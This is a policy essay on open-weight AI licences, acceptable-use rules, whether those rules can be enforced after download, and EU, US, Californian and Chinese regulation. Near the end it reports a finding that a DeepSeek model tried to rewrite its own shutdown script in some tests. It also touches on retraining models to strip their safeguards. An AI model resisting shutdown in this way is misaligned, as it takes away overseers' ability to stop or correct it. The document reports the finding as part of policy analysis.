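Competition probably explains part of the move towards permissive licences. A company choosing between two similar models will often prefer the one its lawyers can approve more quickly. But the trend isn't uniform, as Muse Spark Open shows. A developer can also attach stricter terms to its next model without asking the people who built on the last one.

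### What acceptable-use policies forbid

Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), an early survey of these policies, compared the rules of 30 developers, some with open-weight models and some with closed ones, and counted 127 different restrictions. The policies varied widely in how many uses they banned and which ones, so a company that combined several models could have to follow several sets of rules. Some developers also used their policies to bar competitors or whole industries from using their models.

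Developers published these rules but seldom disclosed how they enforced them, including how they decided what counted as a violation and whether they had ever acted on one.

More recently, Chae and colleagues compared the rules for Llama 4, Qwen, Stable Diffusion, Google's Gemma and the DeepSeek models that have their own licence. All five sets forbid harming others or infringing their rights, breaking the law and deceiving people, but their other restrictions differ. Google restricts sexually explicit content, while Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has rules on high-risk uses and the protection of minors. The rules for Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a type of responsible-AI licence, restrict some medical and legal uses. A hospital that switched models could find that the new rules restricted its triage assistant, even though the assistant's job and the danger to patients had not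 changed.

According to Chae and colleagues, Klyman argued that a developer is justified in restricting conduct only if the rule is clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. Meta's ban on exploiting children easily meets this standard, but its ban on military use does not. People disagree deeply about which military work is legitimate, and after the 2024 exception nobody could have predicted from the text who would be allowed to do it. The ban on operating critical infrastructure is easier to defend as a precaution, since a mistake could cut off a city's electricity, but it also rules out uses that might make the grid safer.

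Most of the popular open-weight models have no acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 106 (21.2%) had one. About 61% had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Another 15% stated no licence, so users had to guess what the developer allowed.

The researchers did not count Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, as having a policy. Alibaba has published one but doesn't mention it in Qwen's licence or model cards. Counting it would have almost doubled the share of models with a policy, to about 40%.

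The two documents also conflict. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, and Chae and colleagues conclude that it leaves no legal room for Alibaba's list of forbidden uses. The penalties in Alibaba's policy include warnings and removal, which make more sense for customers of its hosted services than for someone with a copy of the weights. A careful hospital might follow the policy anyway, but it would be hard to show that the hospital had agreed to do so.

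Chae and colleagues propose a standard policy template and a version of Apache 2.0, rewritten for AI models, that makes the policy part of the licence. Users would then know which rules applied and could compare models more easily. The proposal would help much less with objections to the rules themselves, because each developer would still choose what went into its policy.

### A defence contractor and a platform with 900 million users

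Suppose an American defence contractor wants a model to sort drone footage for the army, and an American messaging platform, which has had 900 million monthly users since before 2025, wants one for a chatbot in its app. Both are considering Llama 4, Muse Spark Open, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4.

| Model | Defence contractor | Platform with 900 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Forbidden by the published policy, but Meta can make an exception | Needs Meta's permission |
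| Muse Spark Open | Forbidden unless Meta agrees otherwise | Free, with a label; needs an agreement if it also sells hosted access to the model |
| Kimi K2 | Allowed; must display the model's name if the product earns more than $20 million a month | Allowed; must display the model's name |
| DeepSeek V4 | Allowed, if it keeps the copyright and licence notice | Allowed, if it keeps the copyright and licence notice |

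The contractor has a better chance with Llama 4 than the published terms suggest, because Meta has already made exceptions for companies like Lockheed Martin. It would still have to ask, and it could not appeal if Meta refused. The same is true of the platform, which probably competes with WhatsApp. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to turn the platform down, and it would not have to explain its decision.

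Under the licence for Muse Spark Open, the platform is no longer too large to qualify, because the terms Riley describes set no user limit for a company that puts the model into its own software. The contractor faces the same ban as before, although Meta had supplied Llama for defence work for two years before writing this licence.

Judging by the licences alone, an American weapons company could use the Chinese models more easily than Meta's. If the contractor's product earned more than $20 million a month, Kimi K2's licence would require it to display the model's name, so American soldiers would see the name of a Chinese model on their screens. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek forbids the contractor to use its model, though American procurement rules or the army's own security staff might well do so.

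These answers apply only to the four models named. Moonshot could attach different terms to any later model, so the contractor's lawyers would have to read Kimi K3's licence in full.

### Deciding to set no limits

DeepSeek's MIT licence avoids many of the problems in Meta's terms. Users don't have to interpret a vague ban on critical infrastructure or depend on a favour from the developer. A small hospital can use V4 without hiring a lawyer, and the university in Nairobi can retrain R1's answers about Taiwan without wondering whether it is removing a "safety measure". DeepSeek's choice not to decide which lawful work deserves a good AI model has some merit if private companies have no special right to make that decision.

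When DeepSeek removed the ban on military use, it made that decision for everyone. The people most affected might include civilians near a battlefield where an army uses the model to choose targets. They had no part in writing the ban, and DeepSeek didn't need their consent to drop it. A permissive licence is therefore as unilateral as a restrictive one. It is also harder to correct, because such licences are generally irrevocable. DeepSeek could restore the ban for its next model, but anyone who already had V4 under the MIT licence could keep using it for military work.

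Meta keeps the power, at least on paper, to forbid a use of Llama 4 or make an exception, while DeepSeek leaves those decisions to whoever runs V4, subject to local law. Neither company gives any of this power to the man waiting in the emergency department. If he suspects that a hospital is misusing Llama, he can report it to an address in Meta's policy, although Meta does not promise to reply. DeepSeek V4's licence contains no rules about use that the hospital could have broken.

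## Whether the rules hold after the download

Meta's licence for Llama 4 forbids military work, while DeepSeek's licence for V4 does not prohibit any use. This difference matters only if someone can hold Llama's users to Meta's terms after they download the files. That depends on whether the terms still apply to copied and modified weights, and whether a court would enforce them.

### From Meta to a nurse in four steps

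Suppose a start-up downloads Llama 4 from Meta's page on Hugging Face. It retrains the model on medical notes, teaches it to answer questions about lethal doses, and posts the result on the same site with an Apache 2.0 label and no mention of Meta's terms. A software company builds a triage assistant on that copy, and a hospital buys the assistant for its nurses. The start-up has arguably broken Meta's ban on removing safety measures and has clearly broken the rule about passing on the licence. The software company and the hospital may never have seen either rule.

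| Step | Does Meta's licence travel with the weights? | Who could notice a breach? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's page on Hugging Face | Yes, and people must accept it before they download | Nobody yet; Meta can see who asked for access but not what they do next | Meta can refuse access, and Hugging Face can remove the files |
| The start-up's modified copy | Only if the start-up includes it | Anyone who compares the public page with the original | Meta can pursue the start-up, and Hugging Face can delete the copy |
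| The triage assistant | Only if the software company learns of it and includes it | The company's own staff, or outsiders if it publishes its code | The company can switch models; Meta has no contract with it |
| The nurse | No; the hospital sees the assistant's own terms | Hospital staff, if they know which model is inside | The hospital can stop using the assistant |

A company can enforce its terms much more easily when it runs the model itself. When a developer used OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, OpenAI banned the developer's account, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) recount in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Meta would first have to discover that the hospital was using Llama, and even then it would have no account to close.

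### How often the terms disappear

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Queen's University in Canada, examines whether projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, keep the licences of the Hugging Face models they use. The researchers searched GitHub for Python programs that load any of about 9,000 popular models. They analysed the code to exclude programs that only mention a model in a comment, which left about 136,000 projects. When a model had an AI-specific licence, such as Meta's, the project kept a licence of that type only 0.4% of the time. The researchers judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's terms.

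The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences are compatible. The rate fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's rules to the same links, and to 1.1% when they used rules from an earlier study. They prefer their own rules because the older ones were written for ordinary software and do not cover restrictions on use. But their figure probably overstates the number of real breaches. Many programs contain only a model's name and fetch the weights from Hugging Face when they run. A programmer who distributes no weights can usually put any licence on the program, and users still get the model from a page that carries its terms.

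In a follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label*, the same group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. They found that AI-specific licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and stated a licence had dropped that type of licence. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. The researchers tracked licence labels rather than full legal texts, so a changed label isn't proof of a breach.

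Terms also disappear when people modify models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 analysis of 1.86 million models, found that fine-tuned models tend to have more permissive licences and shorter documentation than the models they were built from. People modify some models repeatedly, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models modified at least twice made up 7% of downloads.

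Carelessness probably explains more of this than defiance. Even the MIT licence requires people to keep its text and copyright notice, which is easy to do. Yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text. Where a model had the text and a notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Better tools could help people who would comply if they knew how. A prototype from the 2025 study found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications, but it would not stop someone who wanted to misuse a model.

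### Whether anyone owns the weights

An ordinary software licence works because copyright forbids copying without the owner's permission, which the owner gives on conditions. Someone who breaks those conditions can be sued for infringement, even if they got the software from a third party. An American appeals court confirmed in 2008 that open-source licences can work this way. If nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, copyright law doesn't require Meta's permission to copy them, and Meta can do little to enforce its licence against people who never agreed to it.

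Henderson and Lemley, who teach at Princeton and Stanford, think American copyright law probably does not protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, software sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the engineers' role is similar to the client's. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

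The best counter-argument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people rarely write or read it directly. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This seems right for a model trained mostly on web pages, but less obviously so for a small model trained on examples that the developer's staff wrote and selected one by one.

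A developer could instead argue that the weights contain copies of training text it owns. But authors and publishers are already suing AI companies, claiming that models contain copies of their work, and the developer's argument would support that claim. The developer probably owns the code that runs the model, but users can replace that with other software.

Copyright law might not make every rule in a licence enforceable. American courts separate conditions on the right to copy from promises about other behaviour, and a copyright owner can sue for infringement only when someone breaks a condition. A ban on military use could count as a promise, in which case Meta would need a contract to enforce it.

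### What a click commits people to

The start-up clicked to accept Meta's terms. American courts usually enforce online terms if the user had clear notice of them, so Meta has a plausible claim against the start-up. It has almost no claim against the software company, because a contract binds only the people who make it and the software company downloaded the modified copy from a page without Meta's terms. Meta's best argument against the software company is that courts have sometimes enforced terms that come with a piece of software and appear to each new user, but the start-up removed the terms. Even a link to them might not have been enough, since Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a site merely links to.

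The start-up has a possible defence too. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. These include some contract claims, but courts disagree about which ones. In 1996 an appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties, and many courts have followed that ruling. In 2022 an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court decided that Genius was trying to use a contract to control copying.

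Henderson and Lemley think developers would face the same problem if they tried to stop people from training competing models on answers the developers do not own. They expect rules against harmful uses to be more likely to hold, because a ban on impersonation, for example, concerns deception, not copying. On this view, Meta's ban on fraud is more likely to hold than its rule that certain models' names must begin with "Llama".

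If Meta won, it could demand that the start-up delete the model. It could also ask for damages, but it would struggle to show how much money it had lost because a nurse got an answer about painkillers. An order against the start-up would not normally bind the software company or the hospital, whose copies would keep working. Laws against hacking are unlikely to help either. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, misusing a computer system that someone is allowed to access is not hacking under the main federal law, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that removing safeguards from downloaded weights would count.

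California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies on licences. It requires developers to make licensees keep the feature that marks content as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed the feature. A licensee whose licence is revoked loses permission to use the model but still has the weights on their computer.

### The missing court case

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use rules. The nearest example they give is from 2023, when Meta sent copyright notices to have unofficial copies of the first LLaMA taken down. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. It was trying to stop unauthorised copying and had not accused anyone of a forbidden use.

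The image generator Stable Diffusion offered a much clearer opportunity to enforce a licence. Its licence forbids harassment, yet many people have used it and similar models to make fake sexual images of real people. Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit over this. The San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that make such images in August 2024, but under a state law on unfair business practices, which applies regardless of the model's licence.

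Large developers can afford lawyers, so cost alone doesn't explain their restraint. They train their models on other people's material, sometimes against a website's terms, and a judge might have little sympathy for a company that then tried to enforce its own terms. Meta also has more to lose than most because it has used its terms of service to fight companies that collect data from Facebook and Instagram. If it lost a case over Llama because copyright law overrode its terms, those companies could cite the ruling against it.

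The rules still have some effect even when nobody sues. A hospital with a legal department will probably follow Meta's terms if it knows that a product it uses contains Llama, because it doesn't want to be the test case. The rules have the least effect on the people they are most needed for, such as someone using Llama for fraud, who has already accepted a much greater legal risk.

### The power of a hosting site

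Hugging Face is better placed than Meta to act on modified copies because it hosts so many of them. It can make people accept terms before downloading, and it can hide or delete a model without proving a breach of contract in court. In 2022 someone trained GPT-J, an open model, on a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan and used the new model, GPT-4chan, to write thousands of posts there. Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, although GPT-J's permissive licence did not forbid the training or the posting.

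Hugging Face can act only on problems it knows about, and it can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. It also gets little help from users. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) counted more than 1.1 million models on the site, and only 8.5% had attracted a comment or a suggested change. The paper also repeats the criticism that use restrictions are "governance theater" that protects publishers from liability without doing much about the harm.

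A host's decisions can be as unilateral as a developer's. Nobel and colleagues cite David Evan Harris's December 2024 complaint that Hugging Face was refusing to remove projects built on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. They suggest that courts could hold hosts liable for misuse the hosts could have foreseen and prevented. Liability would give Hugging Face a strong reason to investigate such complaints, but Nobel and colleagues warn that it might also discourage companies from hosting open models.

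### Why a model card is not enough

Chae and colleagues found a model card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, but argue that these cards are not enough to govern how the models are used downstream. About a quarter of the cards had no section on safety. Others included a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no explanation of what the developer had tested or when the safeguards had failed. Developers also seldom disclosed in the cards whether another model had supplied the training examples or judged the answers, so a hospital using the model could not tell whose standard of safety it had been trained on. More popular models did not have more thorough cards.

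Even a perfect card only gives information and can't forbid a use or settle who is responsible for one, so Chae and colleagues want to pair it with their standard acceptable-use policy and the rewritten Apache licence that would make the policy binding. The card would follow a standard safety template covering the model's origins, the source of its safety training and its failures under realistic misuse.

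The obvious objection is that developers still could not enforce the licence. Chae and colleagues think copyright in weights is unlikely, and although their draft licence also covers other rights, it could not bind people who never saw it. They accept that lawsuits will be difficult and propose other kinds of pressure: warnings that people must acknowledge before downloading, reports from users, badges for well-documented models, and removal of models that people repeatedly misuse. Most of these would depend on Hugging Face and its users. Even without enforcement, the safety card could give better information to a hospital that wants to choose carefully, provided that whoever modified the model had passed the card on.

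### Control that stays in the weights

Nobody at the hospital had agreed to any terms, so Meta's ban on removing safety measures did not bind the nurse, but she was still using a model that Meta had trained. If the start-up had left the model's refusals in place, the assistant would have refused her question about a lethal dose. Similarly, the student in Nairobi gets DeepSeek's account of Taiwan from a model whose licence sets no rules on its use. People can retrain a model to change these answers, but knowledge that the developer filtered out before training is harder to restore. A developer that wants its decisions to last therefore has to build them into the training or withhold the weights.

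Developers sometimes suggest that their licences do more than this to prevent harm. In early 2024 an American government agency asked whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as health care and criminal justice. Meta responded by citing the high-risk uses that Llama 2's acceptable-use policy prohibits. Those prohibitions may influence careful companies, but they are a poor reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without them, because an attacker willing to retrain a model to remove its safeguards is unlikely to obey its licence.

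Nobel and colleagues explain that a company that has given up control of its weights can argue in court that it did not cause what other people later did with them, so the kind of release that is hardest to reverse may carry the least legal risk. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave that to companies' terms. A law could bind the start-up, the software company and the hospital whether or not they had accepted Meta's licence.

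## Where governments limit the developer's choice

A developer writes its own licence but must obey the law wherever it does business. By December 2026 the European Union had imposed binding duties on anyone offering a large model there, and China had started to register some exports of AI technology. The United States relied mainly on voluntary promises to the White House and a few state laws. Developers that follow all these rules still have a great deal of freedom.

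### The EU's duties and its open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a set of rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They apply to foreign companies too. The European Commission, which enforces them, treats uploading a model to a public site as offering it in the EU. Every developer has four basic duties:

- to keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see;
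- to give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a summary of the content it trained the model on.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They must still meet the other two, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

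In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on which licences qualify. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids people from redistributing the model, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama 4's licence fails because of its limit of 700 million users. The licence for Muse Spark Open probably fails too, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Meta. Apache 2.0 and MIT qualify.

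The guidelines are less strict about safety rules. A licence can restrict uses that would seriously endanger the public, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. If Meta gave up its commercial terms, it could therefore probably keep some narrow bans and still qualify for the exemption. It has little reason to give them up, since the exemption saves only some paperwork and the commercial terms protect its income from hosting.

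### Counting a model's training operations

A model loses the whole exemption if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models and could do harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this total by multiplying the number of weights active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The factor of six comes from about two operations per weight to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the weight.

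DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training V3 took a third of the compute set as the threshold. The further training that turned V3 into R1 also counts, but it used much less compute. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active weights and would cross the threshold if trained on about 40 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3.

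R1 was better than Llama 3.1 at mathematics and programming, so the rule is a poor guide to ability when one developer trains more efficiently than another. The Commission can correct for this by using other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, to designate a model below the threshold. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model doesn't pose the risk.

The developer of a model in this category must test it, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the risks it could create across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. These duties also apply to open models, because lawmakers did not accept that transparency alone makes a very capable model safe. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) expects a frontier release to fall into this category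 whatever its licence.

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, this is especially important for models that a company plans to release openly. The Commission could therefore learn about a model while its developer is still training it, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to upload the weights.

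The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek V4 have had to comply since their release, while R1, Qwen3 and Llama 4, which came out before August 2025, have until 2 August 2027. Withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't reach existing copies, so the threat of a fine before release is much more useful than the power to withdraw the model afterwards.

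### Who drafted the Code of Practice

The Act leaves many details open, such as what counts as adequate testing. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, among them Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 1,000 participants commented on the drafts or attended meetings. They included AI companies, academics, authors' and publishers' groups, and civil society organisations. Model developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers privileged access.

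This was consultation on the scale of involvement. Participants could propose changes, but the experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the member states decided whether it was good enough. Patients and other affected people could take part only through an organisation with the staff to read several long drafts in less than a year. The participants were still a wider group than any developer discussed so far has consulted about its own safety rules.

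The code's safety chapter requires companies to examine four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. Companies must normally involve independent testers and must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable but must justify its limit to the AI Office. Meta could keep its limits for hacking and biology if the AI Office found them reasonable.

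OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's first list of signatories.

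A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused, has to show in some other way that it complies, and it can expect more requests for information. The Act narrows Meta's choices about testing, but Meta still makes the first judgement about whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Federal testing and Meta's delay

No general American law requires a developer to get federal approval before it publishes weights. The Biden administration wrote export rules for the most powerful models in January 2025, but they applied only to closed weights, and the Trump administration withdrew them that May. A ban on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, because some American courts in the 1990s treated encryption code as speech.

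The government has instead asked for early access. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). CAISI had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before any trusted partners received them.

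Drawing on New York Times reporting, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that by late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to government reviews of its AI. Officials had been pressing the company by email. Stanciuc calls the reviews voluntary "at least in name", but a company that wants the same government to loosen rules on training data would find it awkward to keep refusing.

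Public documents don't show whether Meta then signed a testing agreement. The administration completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check which dangers the government tests for, or whether it tests open models, which can't be withdrawn after release, more strictly than closed ones.

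Meta did join the next initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that several companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

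An auditor could make it harder for Meta to ignore its own framework. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor can confirm that staff followed a procedure without asking whether the procedure protects the public. The six companies do not include Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, or any Chinese developer.

### California's disclosure law

State law is stricter in that companies can't withdraw from it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. By the estimate above, pre-training Llama 3.1 took fewer operations than that. Muse Spark Open would have needed about 400 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach California's threshold, so its pre-training probably fell far short too.

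A developer above the limit that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new model of this size. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

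SB 53 leaves the substance of a safety framework to the company and sets no level of danger at which the company has to stop. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. But if it broke a strict framework to release a model on time, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Meta can still rewrite its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

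New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The federal government opposes both laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

### The dispute over Chinese weights in America

American politicians have argued more about Chinese open models than about American ones. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic on a large scale to build its models. At almost the same time, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open weights, and OpenAI added its name, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

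The companies had commercial reasons to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft rents out computers to people who use the models, and Meta was about to resume its own releases. A hospital that depends on a downloaded model shares their interest here, but the letter isn't evidence of what hospitals or patients want.

The argument resumed on 20 November, when the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open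 models as a replacement.

Some common worries about Chinese technology, such as data leaks or a supplier cutting off service, don't apply when a hospital runs a model's weights on its own computers. But the model could still have a political slant, weak safeguards or a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. These risks are good reasons to test any model, including an American one, before using it in a power station or an army, although a government may reasonably worry more about a developer that answers to a rival state.

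The chairs' proposals would restrict American users but would not directly affect what Moonshot trains or releases. They would disadvantage organisations that follow the law, including the defence contractor that could have used DeepSeek V4 under its MIT licence. Meta and Amazon would gain customers who now have a cheaper alternative.

### China's support for openness and its demand for control

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness". He also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension in Chinese policy, which has long demanded both development and security, and warns against treating Xi's remark on openness as a promise.

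The Chinese government has had several reasons to allow open releases. These releases bring Chinese technology into companies around the world, attract investors to start-ups and may send customers to Chinese cloud services. They also suit companies that can't get enough advanced chips to serve all their users themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models would change the policy, since the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a model that made serious cyberattacks on China much easier would be more likely to do so.

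In China, the government could use legal or other means to stop a company from releasing weights, according to Webster. It allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 to be released, so officials presumably did not consider them too dangerous. Liang Wenfeng may decide alone within DeepSeek, but only as long as the government does not object.

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's best models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports.

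ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, for the limits on large models. The controls would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10^26 training operations or abilities that rank among the world's ten best. Models trained on what China calls "core data" could not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" would face restrictions at any size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit, but a successor might exceed it, and the controls could still cover a smaller model because of its abilities.

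The draft restricts open-source releases much less than those limits suggest. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that models already released openly are outside the controls and that future open releases would receive a licence automatically. Yuyuan Tantian described the procedure as "immediate reporting and export". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that access through an API, an app or a website does not count as an export. Alibaba could therefore sell access to its Max models abroad without a licence, while a company that published equally capable weights would have to register first.

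Registration began on the day of the proposal, although the draft stayed open for public comment until 15 November. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this. No final version of the rules appears to be public as of early December.

An automatic licence doesn't stop anyone today, but it gives officials a list of coming releases and a procedure they could later make slower or stricter. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so now. That seems the best reading of the draft. A company outside China that relies on future versions of Qwen now has to consider the Chinese government's decisions as well as Alibaba's.

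DeepSeek released R1 and V4 without a published safety framework, but on 3 December 2026 it issued its own 12-page policy, which requires separate approval for hosted services and open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. About a week before DeepSeek issued the policy, the safety group Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards, and in 12% with filters on. That difference is a good reason to approve hosted and downloadable versions separately.

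The policy's title uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have had European regulators in mind. The approvals remain internal, and DeepSeek can change the policy at any time unless a law requires it to keep one.

### What the law offers the patient

The rules affect the four decisions unevenly, and they reach the safety policy more often than the terms of use.

| Rules | Training objectives | Safety policy | Release | Terms of use | Part for affected people |
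|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy and a summary of training content | Tests and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Free choice, though some terms forfeit the exemption | Complaints; consultation on the code, mainly through organisations |
| US federal testing and accord | None | Voluntary tests, safety teams and auditors | Possible delay of up to 30 days if the company agrees | None | None |
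| California's SB 53 | None | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | A public report, but no power to block | None | Anyone can report a critical safety incident |
| China | Content rules for public services | Content tests; the state can demand more | Registration for exports of the most capable models, with automatic licences for open source | None | Public comments on the draft export rules |

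Suppose the man who swallowed the painkillers lives in Lyon, and the hospital's triage assistant ranked him wrongly. The AI Act classifies software for emergency triage as high-risk. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, he can ask the hospital to explain what part the software played in the decision. Those rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. He can also complain to a national regulator, which must consider his complaint but doesn't have to act on it. If the hospital built the assistant itself, the hospital can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.

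A separate EU law on defective products may help him more. Member states must apply it to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. He could claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective triage system without proving carelessness. The law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and courts will have to decide whether this exemption covers weights that a company gives away partly to sell cloud services. If it does, he could still sue a company that built a commercial product on those weights.

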